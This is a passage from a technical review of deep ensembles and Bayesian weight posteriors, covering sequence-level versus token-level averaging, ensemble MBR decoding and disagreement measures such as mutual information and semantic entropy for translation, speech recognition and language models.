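This is a problem for ensembles of fine-tuned models, which all start from the same pretrained weights. Their training runs differ only in data order and, if they use LoRA, in the adapter's random starting values. Fort and colleagues also tested a sampler that raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles during one run, as a snapshot ensemble does. Models from different cycles differed significantly less than independently trained ones, and they suspected this was because the cycles shared a starting point. This is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, since these networks had no pretraining.

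If fine-tuned models stay near one solution, an ensemble of them has less advantage over a Gaussian. Along with the reason Daheim and colleagues suggest, this could explain why a Gaussian did better relative to an ensemble when they used adapters.

To judge how differently the solutions predict, it helps to know how different they could be. Two classifiers with ten classes and 90% accuracy would disagree on about 19% of images if their errors were unrelated. Fort and colleagues found that independently trained networks fell short of this kind of limit, so their errors partly overlap. But they differed much more than models from a single run. In one test, the networks had learned to recognize animals and vehicles, and the test images showed house numbers. For each method, Fort and colleagues took five models and measured how far their predictions diverged from the group's average:

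| Source of the five models | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with some correlations between weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with one variance per weight | 0.034 |

A wider Gaussian would give more varied but less accurate models. Fort and colleagues found that, at the same accuracy, models sampled from around one solution still differed less from each other than independently trained ones did. This difference in diversity grew with harder datasets and stronger networks. They fitted their Gaussians much as SWAG does, so the result might not hold for a Gaussian learned with a variational method.

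*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) includes a variational method, IVON, in tests on networks that make predictions from tables of data. Deep ensembles improved the average log-probability of the correct answers by 1.7–3.1% over their average member. Averaging models drawn from IVON's Gaussian improved it by 0.2–2.5% over the model at the Gaussian's mean, with smaller gains in larger networks. The two methods' gains have different baselines, so they are not directly comparable, but the trend with size matches what Fort and colleagues saw.

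There is also evidence against the fourth premise, at least for posteriors more flexible than a Gaussian. Sommer and Rügamer report a test on a small regression task about airfoils, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. The ensemble needed 35 members to match a single Markov chain that drew 1,000 samples around one solution, and it took longer to train even though its runs could share ten processor cores. However, each prediction requires running up to 1,000 models for the chain, compared with 35 for the ensemble.

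Another objection is that the premises, even if true, don't explain why ensembles work. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) describes two studies by Abe and colleagues in which a single larger model with the same accuracy as an ensemble gave equally good uncertainty estimates. On this view, ensembles estimate uncertainty better because they are more accurate, not because their members differ.

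### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true, and averages only because there is not yet enough data to identify it. An ensemble combines models to make a more powerful one, which they said can help even if none of the models is true.

*Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2021) argues that deep ensembles do approximate Bayesian inference. In practice, one can average over only perhaps 10 to 100 settings of the weights, so the best settings to evaluate lie in regions with a lot of posterior probability and predict differently from each other. Random draws from the exact posterior could even be a worse choice, because several might land in the same region and add little.

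They support this with a regression problem small enough to run a compute-heavy sampler as a reference, with ten chains of 500 samples each. Adding members brought the ensemble's predictions much closer to the reference, while adding draws from a variational Gaussian hardly helped. On image classification, ensembles were closer to the reference than a variational Gaussian and about as close as samplers that use small batches of data.

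Wilson and Izmailov also answer several common objections. Ensembles do have a prior, in the form of weight decay. They don't converge to the exact posterior as the number of members grows, but the Laplace approximation and a variational Gaussian don't converge to it with more draws either. Giving every member the same weight is reasonable because the members have similar losses.

*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the probability of a member ending at a given solution equals the probability that its random starting weights lie in the region from which training leads there. For example, if solutions A and B each have half of the posterior probability but 80% of random starts lead to A, about 80% of the members will end at A, no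 matter how many are trained.

This rules out treating the members as draws from the posterior. It is less of a problem for Wilson and Izmailov, who don't require random draws, but it weakens their defence of equal weights if several members reach the same solution. That seldom happens with few members and many solutions. When Wild and colleagues ran 20 members on an artificial loss function with 2,000 minima, 16 of them each reached a minimum that no other member did.

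Wild and colleagues also built two ensembles with better theoretical guarantees. One adds a prior and random noise to the training, so that the members would follow the posterior if training lasted long enough. The other also makes the members repel each other. On eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the lowest average loss on three, the noisy one on three and the repelling one on two. They explain that each member tends to stay near the first solution it reaches, so the theoretical advantage doesn't appear in practice.

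Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging, but with an unusual prior. In empirical Bayes, one learns the prior from the data, by choosing the one that makes the observed data most probable. Their argument goes like this:

1. The probability of the data under a prior $\pi$ is the average $\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi}[p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)]$.
2. If any prior is allowed, this average is highest when $\pi$ puts all its probability on the weights that maximize $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$.
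3. All those weights make the data equally probable, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The posterior is the same as the prior.
4. Training $M$ networks finds $M$ such settings of the weights. A prior that gives each of them probability $1/M$ is optimal, and the ensemble's prediction is the exact Bayesian average under it.

The fourth step assumes that every run reaches the highest possible likelihood, which weight decay and early stopping usually prevent. The result also applies to a single network, since a prior that puts all its probability on one maximum-likelihood solution is optimal too, so it doesn't explain why five members are better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that they don't identify which of the infinitely many optimal priors gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such a prior may be too strong because the data don't change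 it. They see no conflict with Wild and colleagues, who assume a prior fixed in advance.

Sommer and Rügamer call ensembles a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) describes one, in which the network has one hidden layer with exactly as many units as the true function needs and the amount of data grows without limit. The posterior then concentrates on the true network and the reorderings of its hidden units, all equally probable, and a deep ensemble approaches a distribution of the same form. But the reorderings all make the same predictions, so no uncertainty about the predictions remains for the ensemble to estimate. If the network has spare units, two of them can split the contribution of one true unit in any proportion, so the posterior covers a continuous range of weights instead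 of separate points.

### What depends on the answer

Whether a deep ensemble approximates a posterior affects how we interpret its predictions. Suppose four of five members prefer "Mon amie" to "Mon ami". If the members were draws from the posterior, 80% would be a rough estimate of the posterior probability of weights that prefer "Mon amie". We can't assume they are, because their random starting weights affect which solutions they reach. We would have to check on held-out data how often the majority is right when four of five members agree. Draws from an approximate posterior need the same check.

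Whether ensembles approximate a posterior also affects how to interpret comparisons between methods. Researchers have often taken the success of ensembles as evidence against Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov object that if an ensemble is closer to the exact Bayesian average than a Gaussian posterior is, its success is evidence for averaging over the weights. In that case, an experiment that compares ensembles with Gaussian posteriors compares two approximations to the same average.

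Finally, the Bayesian view suggests improving ensembles by adding the uncertainty around each member's solution. Wilson and Izmailov report that a method of this kind, MultiSWAG, outperformed plain ensembles. But a better approximation to the posterior doesn't always predict better. Wilson and Izmailov also cite work in which ensembles beat exact Bayesian averaging when the test data differed somewhat from the training data, as happens when a translation model is used in an unfamiliar domain.

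Ensembles can also be justified without a posterior. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) studies them using the bootstrap, which estimates how much a fitted model would change if it were trained on a different sample of data.

### Adding a local posterior to each member

In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested the improvement that the Bayesian view suggests. They trained 30 networks from different random starts for each of five combinations of network and dataset, covering image classification, the sentiment of short texts and a property of molecules. Around each network they fitted three approximate posteriors: SWAG, a Laplace approximation for the last layer only, and a version of that Laplace approximation reshaped by a learned transformation so that it need not be Gaussian.

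They then built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members from random combinations of these networks. The plain ensembles used each network's trained weights. The others drew 200 models in total, divided equally among the members' posteriors. On an image dataset with 100 classes, the average loss was as follows (standard errors were 0.002 or less):

| Members | Plain ensemble | With SWAG | With last-layer Laplace | With reshaped Laplace |
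|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.805 |

Fitting a posterior around a single network helped, but training a second network helped more. By five members the plain ensemble had the lowest loss, and its lead grew with more members. The other datasets mostly showed the same pattern, although on the molecule data some ensembles with local posteriors remained slightly better.

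SWAG performed worse than the plain ensemble despite using far more compute. With 20 members, SWAG ran 200 models for each prediction, while the plain ensemble ran 20. To choose SWAG's learning rate, Jordahn and colleagues also tried 21 values for every network, each for 100 passes over the data. Training a network originally took at most 100 passes, so the search for each network used enough compute to train about 20 more members.

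Calibration may explain part of the result. With one network, SWAG reduced the calibration error from 6.6 to 2.0 points, but with twenty members its error was 7.9 points, compared with 4.9 for the plain ensemble. Averaging models that disagree makes the combined prediction less confident, which corrects for overconfident members but makes well-calibrated members underconfident as a group.

Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Drawing more than 200 models made no difference. When they learned a separate weight for each member, the weights came out almost exactly equal, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's defence of equal weighting. But narrowing the posteriors improved nearly every ensemble they tried it on. For SWAG on a ten-class image dataset, an intermediate width beat both the full width and the plain ensemble, most clearly with five or ten members. A posterior that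 suits a single network may therefore be too wide for a member of an ensemble.

Jordahn and colleagues found a similar pattern with IVON. With the smaller of two networks on the ten-class dataset, a single IVON model had a loss of 0.179, against 0.222 for ordinary training, but an ensemble of twenty IVON models had a loss of 0.145, against 0.139 for twenty ordinary ones. IVON also did badly on some tasks, reaching 65.5% accuracy on sentiment, against 81.8% for ordinary training. Jordahn and colleagues think more tuning would help but found that it took too much compute, so these results are weak evidence about what IVON can do.

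Even with 10 or 20 members, local posteriors detected unfamiliar inputs slightly better than plain ensembles did, but their predictions on familiar data were slightly worse.

Fort and colleagues found earlier that ensembling and sampling around each solution complement each other, but that the benefit of sampling shrank as the individual networks got better. This may be why the benefit mostly disappeared here.

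Better local posteriors might change the result. Jordahn and colleagues note that their local posteriors were crude, since each was either Gaussian or limited to the last layer. Sommer and Rügamer report a loss of 0.26 for Markov chains started from trained networks, compared with 0.30 for a deep ensemble, on a ten-class image task with an 11-million-weight network.

For now, Jordahn and colleagues recommend a last-layer posterior if memory allows only a few members, and otherwise a larger plain ensemble. They tested only tasks with a single label or number as output, so their results don't show whether the same advice holds for translation, where small differences between members can add up over many tokens.

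## Combining several models and measuring their disagreement on a sequence

An ensemble of classifiers averages the probabilities its members give to each label. In an ensemble of sequence models, each member's probability for an output is a product of next-token probabilities, so one also has to choose whether to average before or after multiplying. The two orders give different results.

### Averaging tokens or whole outputs

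Sequence-level averaging multiplies first. Each member computes the probability of the complete output, and the ensemble takes the mean of these products:

$$p_{\text{seq}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{t=1}^{L} p_m(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Token-level averaging takes the mean at every position and then multiplies the means:

$$p_{\text{tok}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

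Suppose an output has two tokens, and one ensemble member gives each token a probability of 0.9 while the other gives each 0.1. Averaging the members' probabilities for the whole sequence gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Averaging their probabilities at each token and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Sequence-level averaging assumes that one member generated the whole output, so sampling from it means picking a member at random and letting it generate until the end marker. Token-level averaging corresponds to picking a new member at random for every token, so a sentence can begin with one member's wording and continue with another's. The Bayesian average over weights is sequence-level because it assumes that a single setting of the weights generated the whole sentence.

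One can also generate from the sequence-level average token by token, weighting each member by the probability it gave to the tokens so far. In the example, the first token has probability 0.5, and the members' weights then become 0.9 and 0.1. The second token gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 is again 0.41. Over a long output, one member tends to get most of the weight. If one member gives every token 0.7 and another gives 0.6, the first has about 96% of the weight after 20 tokens. The ensemble then behaves much like a single model, while token-level averaging keeps using all the members.

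Malinin and Gales compared the two using deep ensembles. They trained ten English-to-German translators on 4.5 million sentence pairs, ten English-to-French translators on 40.8 million pairs, and six speech recognizers on 960 hours of audiobooks. They decoded with beam search. Word error rate measures mistakes in the speech transcripts, so lower is better.

| | German, BLEU | French, BLEU | Clean speech, word error rate | Harder speech, word error rate |
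|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 28.8 | 45.4 | 5.6 | 14.7 |
| Sequence-level average | 29.9 | 46.3 | 4.5 | 12.6 |
| Token-level average | 30.1 | 46.5 | 4.2 | 11.3 |

Token-level averaging did slightly better throughout, although its lead in translation is no larger than the variation between single models. Malinin and Gales speculate that this method suits beam search, which also works token by token. They found that four to six translation models, or two to three speech recognizers, gave most of the full ensemble's gain.

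Later work on language models has also used token-level averaging. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats the weights as drawn afresh at every token, and justifies this by calling the sequence-level version incompatible with token-by-token generation. That claim is too strong, since the reweighting described above makes the two compatible.

### Three ways to run MBR decoding with several members

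MBR decoding chooses the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the others. Daheim and colleagues give three ways to do this with several models.

The simplest is to pool. Every member generates its own hypothesis set $\mathcal{H}_m$, and ordinary MBR decoding runs on all the candidates together:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{all}}} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{all}}} u(h, r)$$

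As with a single model, the pool has to keep duplicates so that probable sentences count for more. Daheim and colleagues point out that an earlier method by Kobayashi merged duplicates.

Alternatively, one can score each member's candidates separately and add up the scores of any candidate that appears in more than one set:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{all}}} \sum_{m:\, h \in \mathcal{H}_m} \; \sum_{r \in \mathcal{H}_m} u(h, r)$$

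This takes fewer utility evaluations, and each member's scores can be computed on a different machine.

The remaining option is to generate one hypothesis set from the token-level average and run ordinary MBR decoding on it.

Pooling and separate scoring both come from sequence-level averaging. The expected similarity of a candidate $h$ under the ensemble is

$$\sum_{y} \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(y \mid x)\Big)\, u(h, y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Big(\sum_y p_m(y \mid x)\, u(h, y)\Big)$$

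The left side leads to pooling, and the right side leads to scoring candidates separately for each member and adding the scores. The two sides are equal only if every candidate is compared with samples from every member. Separate scoring takes less compute because it skips the comparisons between members, but this can change which candidate is chosen.

Suppose three members produce two candidates each (the numbers are invented). Two members translate correctly, and any two of their four candidates have a similarity of 0.7. The third member makes the same mistake twice, so its two candidates have a similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.2 to the correct ones. Pooling compares each candidate with the other five, which gives correct candidates an average similarity of 0.50 and wrong ones 0.35, so it selects a correct translation. Separate scoring compares each candidate only with the other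 one from the same member, so the correct candidates get 0.7, the wrong ones get 0.95, and it selects a wrong translation.

A member that keeps producing the same output can therefore outweigh the others under separate scoring. This may not happen often, since Daheim and colleagues found that separate scoring and pooling performed about equally well in most of their tests. Pooling did better when they combined different prompted language models, but it also used more utility evaluations in that comparison.

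Pooling and separate scoring need only the generated text, so they also work for models whose interface doesn't return probabilities. Generating from the token-level average requires a shared vocabulary and every member's next-token probabilities at every step.

The similarity scores can also flag risky inputs. Daheim and colleagues add up the similarities within a hypothesis set and let the system abstain when the total is low. But a low total can come either from disagreement between members or from a sentence having many good translations, in which case even two samples from the same member can differ.

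### Measuring disagreement on the next token

To separate disagreement from ambiguity, one can compare the members' probabilities. The next token is the easier case.

In the earlier example of "Mon ami" and "Mon amie", the average prediction is 0.5 for each word whether two members both give each word 0.5 or each give 0.9 to a different word, so its entropy is one bit in both cases.

Mutual information subtracts the ambiguity that the members see individually. Let $p_m$ be member $m$'s next-token distribution, $\bar p$ the average of these distributions and $H$ the entropy:

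$$\text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average of $\log (p/q)$ over tokens drawn from $p$, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. When both members give 0.5, each has an entropy of one bit, so the mutual information is zero. When they give 0.9 to different tokens, each has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits.

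Expected pairwise KL divergence compares the members with each other instead of with their average, and reverse mutual information swaps the two arguments of the divergence:

$$\text{EPKL} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_m \sum_n \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, p_n), \qquad \text{RMI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_m)$$

Malinin and Gales introduced reverse mutual information and showed that the three measures are linked by a simple identity:

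$$\text{EPKL} = \text{MI} + \text{RMI}$$

The expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL) is the sum of the mutual information (MI) and the reverse mutual information (RMI). This follows from writing $\log (p_m/p_n)$ as $\log (p_m/\bar p) + \log (\bar p/p_n)$. Averaging the first term over tokens from $p_m$ and then over $m$ gives MI. In the second term, averaging over $m$ turns the token distribution $p_m$ into $\bar p$, and averaging over $n$ then gives RMI. In the example where the members disagree, MI is 0.531, RMI is 0.737 and EPKL is 1.268.

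The measures behave differently when members are very confident. If the members give 0.999 instead of 0.9 to different tokens, mutual information rises to 0.99 bits and reverse mutual information to 3.98. With $M$ members, mutual information can't exceed $\log_2 M$ bits. Reverse mutual information has no such limit, because it keeps growing as one member's probability approaches zero for a token to which the others give high probability.

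Only mutual information splits the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ into a disagreement part and an ambiguity part. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists several newer measures that replace $\bar p$ with another reference distribution. It shows that each equals mutual information plus the divergence from $\bar p$ to that reference, so mutual information is the smallest measure of this kind.

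Mutual information estimated from a few members tends to be too low, since a small group shows less variety than a large one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the estimate from $M$ members by $M/(M-1)$, which doubles it when $M=2$. The correction assumes that the members are independent draws with similar predictions, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note isn't exactly true in practice. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes a related criticism, that splitting the entropy to get mutual information treats the members' average as the exact Bayesian average, which a finite ensemble doesn't provide. Some researchers prefer pairwise measures for this reason.

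*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) gives a version of EPKL that leaves out the comparison of each member with itself. This version is $M/(M-1)$ times larger than the one above, and its expected value doesn't depend on the number of members if they are drawn independently. The paper lists as a drawback that the number of comparisons grows with the square of $M$. The identity avoids this because MI and RMI need only $M$ comparisons each, and multiplying their sum by $M/(M-1)$ gives the same result.

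Unlike these measures, spread uses the correct answer, because it is the average loss of the members minus the loss of their combined prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe how averaging the members' probabilities lowers the loss by the spread and raises the entropy by the mutual information. This rise in entropy can make an ensemble of well-calibrated members underconfident.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also use a geometric average, which averages log-probabilities and rescales the result. The spread then equals the average divergence from the combined prediction to the members, so for a given context it doesn't depend on the next token. This spread nearly equals the mutual information when the members' predictions are close. In the paper's experiments, all three measures shrank slowly and at similar rates as models grew.

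### From one token to a whole sequence

The same definitions apply to whole outputs if $p_m$ is member $m$'s distribution over complete sequences. But computing the measures exactly is infeasible, because each one sums over every possible output. Malinin and Gales's translation models used a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{128}$ possible outputs of 28 tokens, and every member would have to score each of them.

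The alternative is to estimate the sums from a few generated outputs. Whole-output estimates use the probability of each output. For example, they estimate total uncertainty by averaging $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over the outputs. Token-by-token estimates compute the entropy or disagreement of the next-token distributions at every position of an output and add the results. They take into account all the tokens the model could have chosen, so they depend less on the particular words generated and vary less when there are few samples.

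Long outputs accumulate more uncertainty than short ones, so Malinin and Gales divide each estimate by the output's length. Without this step, their score for detecting bad English-to-German translations fell by about a third.

The compute a measure needs depends on which distribution the outputs must come from. Mutual information and EPKL average over outputs from each member, so estimating them over whole outputs requires separate samples from every member. Reverse mutual information averages over outputs from the ensemble, which ordinary ensemble decoding already produces. Every member computes its next-token probabilities during decoding, so the measures in the "yes" cells below need no further model runs.

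| Measure | Average runs over outputs from | Whole-output estimate free with ensemble decoding? | Token-by-token estimate free with ensemble decoding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | the ensemble | yes | yes |
| Mutual information | each member | no | yes, but inexact |
| Pairwise KL divergence | each member | no | yes, but inexact |
| Reverse mutual information | the ensemble | yes | yes |

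"Inexact" means that the estimate doesn't approach the sequence-level value even with unlimited samples. In the opening example, the vocabulary has only two tokens, and at both positions one member gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The token-by-token estimate is 0.531 bits at each position, or 1.06 in total. But with two members, the mutual information for the whole output can't exceed one bit, and its exact value is 0.74. The token-by-token sum is too high because it doesn't account for the fact that, if one member wrote both tokens, the first token is evidence of which member it was, so the second adds less information.

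The sum is exact assuming a new member for every token, as Zhang and colleagues prove for their method. Whether an estimate is biased therefore depends on whether the target is the token-level or the sequence-level average. The identity EPKL = MI + RMI also requires a consistent choice of average. For whole outputs, it holds with the sequence-level average but not in general with the token-level one.

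Malinin and Gales generated outputs with beam search instead of sampling. Beam search returns each output once, however probable it is, so they weighted each output by its probability. For translation, they flattened these weights so that less probable outputs counted more, which helped detect unfamiliar inputs. Flattening made detection worse for speech recognition. They suggest the results differ because a sentence can have several good translations but a recording has only one correct transcript.

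### What Malinin and Gales found

Malinin and Gales tested the measures on two tasks, using the ensembles described above. The first was finding bad outputs. They sorted the translations from most to least uncertain, replaced them one by one with human references, and tracked how fast average quality rose. A score of 100 means the order is as good as sorting by actual quality, and 0 means it is no better than random.

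| | English to German | English to French | Clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty, whole-output | 45.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 |
| Total uncertainty, token-by-token | 28.1 | 25.9 | 61.2 |
| Mutual information, token-by-token | 27.3 | 29.8 | 59.0 |
| Reverse mutual information, whole-output | 28.9 | 32.4 | 61.0 |

The best score was the ensemble's log-probability for its own output, divided by length. This makes sense because an output can be bad either because the models disagree or because the sentence is ambiguous, so a score that leaves out ambiguity discards useful information. The results for translation are low partly because the test identified bad translations by their BLEU against one reference, which gives a good translation a low score if its wording differs.

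The second task was to detect unfamiliar input. The table shows, for the English-to-German ensemble, the percent chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random English news sentence, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Pairwise KL | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobook transcripts | 74.1 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 75.0 |
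| English with its tokens shuffled | 82.7 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| French | 21.7 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 79.6 |
| German | 34.9 | 76.1 | 79.9 | 89.2 |

(The figures for total uncertainty and reverse mutual information are whole-output estimates, and the others are token-by-token.)

Disagreement was much more useful here. Total uncertainty failed to detect French and German input because the models confidently copied the source. The members still differed enough for the disagreement measures to detect it, and reverse mutual information did so best.

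But disagreement also failed in one case, when the English-to-French ensemble received German. Mutual information scored 38.9, worse than guessing, and only the whole-output estimate of reverse mutual information stayed above 50, at 67.8. Malinin and Gales suggest that copying was so strong on this language that it suppressed disagreement as well. To test the role of copying, they gave the English-to-German models German sentences with fixed English translations, which the models could not have copied, and measured the uncertainty of those translations. Detection was then nearly perfect, at 98.9 for total uncertainty and 99.4 for reverse mutual information.

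For speech, the choice of measure made little difference. Recordings of meetings, for instance, scored 97.9 with total uncertainty and 97.4 with reverse mutual information. A speech recognizer can't copy its input, and it tends to be less confident when the recording is unlike its training data.

Measures based on token-level averaging usually worked better than those based on sequence-level averaging, and the gap was widest for mutual information. On German input, its score fell from 76.1 with token-level averaging to 41.9 with sequence-level averaging. Malinin and Gales leave the reason open, but the reweighting described earlier may be the cause. After several tokens, the sequence-level average follows whichever member gave the output the highest probability, so its entropy mostly reflects that member.

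The experiments tested only deep ensembles. The formulas apply equally to models drawn from a weight posterior, but these results don't show whether such models would disagree enough on French or German input.

### Earlier measures based on dropout

Two studies from the same period used Monte Carlo dropout instead of separately trained models. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, measured disagreement by comparing the translations themselves. Their measure, BLEUVar, works as follows:

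1. Run beam search several times with different dropout patterns to get one translation from each.
2. Compute the BLEU score between every pair of translations, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Add up $(1 - \text{BLEU})^2$ over all pairs.
4. Return the translation that differs least from the others.

The last step amounts to MBR decoding with one candidate per member. The theoretical formula compares two outputs of the same member, which would measure ambiguity more than disagreement, but the experiments compare outputs from different members.

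A German-to-English model trained on 4.6 million sentence pairs was tested on 3,000 German and 3,000 Dutch sentences. Dutch shares many words with German, so the input looks plausible to someone who reads neither language. With BLEU on its usual 0-to-100 scale, average BLEUVar ranged from 1,503 to 2,794 for German and from 4,772 to 7,043 for Dutch, depending on sentence length. Among the German sentences, the 20% of translations with the lowest BLEUVar scored 42.9 BLEU, compared with 32.1 for a random 20%.

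Malinin and Gales later tried the same idea on their deep ensemble, and it did much worse than reverse mutual information. It scored 80.8 on shuffled English, and its 46.8 on French input was slightly worse than guessing. This is compatible with the result of Xiao and colleagues, whose model produced different nonsense from each dropout pattern when given Dutch input. The models of Malinin and Gales often copied the French, so their outputs resembled each other. Comparing texts also counts paraphrases as disagreement and requires a separate beam search for each member.

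Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether such measures predict human ratings. They translated Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs, and professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100. For each test sentence they ran the model 30 times with dropout and computed three scores:

- The average log-probability per token of the translation, over the 30 runs.
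- The variance of that value across the runs.
- The average similarity between translations generated with different dropout patterns, using METEOR.

The table gives the correlation of each score with the human ratings on 1,000 sentences per pair. Fomicheva and colleagues reversed the sign for variance, since a high variance should indicate a bad translation. The last column shows the results for a model trained on 7,000 rated translations from the same pair.

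| Language pair | One model's log-probability | Dropout average | Dropout variance | Dropout similarity | Trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala–English | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.307 | 0.513 | 0.473 |
| Nepali–English | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.299 | 0.600 | 0.546 |
| Estonian–English | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.356 | 0.612 | 0.635 |
| Romanian–English | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.332 | 0.669 | 0.763 |
| English–German | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.164 | 0.172 | 0.273 |
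| English–Chinese | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.232 | 0.313 | 0.371 |

Variance, the purest measure of disagreement in the table, was worse than a single model's log-probability for every language pair. Averaging the log-probability over the dropout runs helped for every pair. Malinin and Gales also found that total uncertainty is better than disagreement for finding bad translations. The correlations for English–German are low for every method, probably because most of the translations were good and there was little variation in quality to predict.

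The similarity score measures how alike a model's translations of the same sentence are across runs with dropout on. For an Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika, the model's translation was about a silver thread and a candle, and one dropout run produced "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin". For a sentence that the model translated well, the dropout runs gave near-identical paraphrases.

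Fomicheva and colleagues also compared dropout with a deep ensemble of four Estonian–English models on 400 sentences. The correlation between log-probability and human ratings was 0.482 for one model, 0.526 with dropout and 0.538 for the ensemble. The ensemble's translations were also rated higher, averaging 61.2 compared with 58.9. With 400 sentences, the difference in correlation between dropout and the ensemble is too small to be reliable.

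### What has followed

Researchers still often measure diversity by comparing generated texts. Daheim and colleagues, for example, generate one translation per ensemble member by always taking the most probable next token, and report 100 minus the average BLEU between these translations. They use this score to explain why some ensembles gain more than others, not to judge individual sentences.

For language models, researchers have moved towards the token-by-token measures. Zhang and colleagues generate an answer to a mathematics problem with the original model, then add random low-rank noise to its attention weights and measure how much the perturbed versions disagree at each token. They score the answer by summing the token-level mutual information. This score identified wrong answers better than the usual confidence scores on three mathematics benchmarks. The method requires no training,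 but its noise has the same chosen strength throughout a layer, whereas IVON learns a variance for each weight. The noise therefore doesn't reflect which weights the training data determined well.

Their setting differs from translation because a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so a wrong answer can't be mistaken for an alternative wording, and the evaluation doesn't use BLEU. This may be why disagreement did better there than in the tests of bad translations, but the models, ensemble members and baselines also differ, and those differences could also explain the result.

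### Scores that sample one model repeatedly

Many uncertainty scores for language models don't vary the weights. The best known is semantic entropy. As *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes it, the method samples several answers from one model, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. If five answers form groups of three and two, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. It is zero if all five agree and 2.32 bits if all five differ.

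Grouping sampled outputs by meaning keeps differences in wording from adding to the measured uncertainty. For example, "The train leaves at half past nine" and "The train departs at 9:30" fall into one group. But the samples all come from the same weights. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the weights, which changes the next-token distributions, from decoding, which adds variation when it turns those distributions into text. Repeated sampling keeps the distributions fixed, so it can't show how they would change with different weights.

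Semantic entropy, like any score from one set of weights, mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer five times. *Semantic Energy* (2025) presents such a case and concludes that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that hasn't learned a fact may also spread its guesses over several answers, which would make semantic entropy high for an epistemic reason.

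Semantic entropy can also be computed for several models. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) averages the models' distributions over groups of answers and takes the entropy of the average. This entropy equals the average semantic entropy of the individual models plus a term for their disagreement, which is mutual information applied to meanings instead of tokens. Suppose two models each produce one wrong program every time, but the two programs behave differently. Each model has a semantic entropy of zero, while the ensemble has one bit, all of it from disagreement. If both models produced the same wrong program, the ensemble's entropy would also be zero.

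*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) calls dropout and deep ensembles computationally infeasible for large language models, and describes methods that vary the input instead. These methods ask the same model several clarified versions of an ambiguous question. The formula for mutual information stays the same, but its terms change meaning. If the answers change with the clarification, the question was ambiguous, so the disagreement term is aleatoric. The entropy that remains once the question is clear counts as epistemic. A score labelled "mutual information" can therefore measure either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, depending on whether the inputs or the weights vary. The claim of infeasibility applies better to ensembles of fully trained models than to ensembles of adapters.

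## What disagreement between models reveals and what it misses

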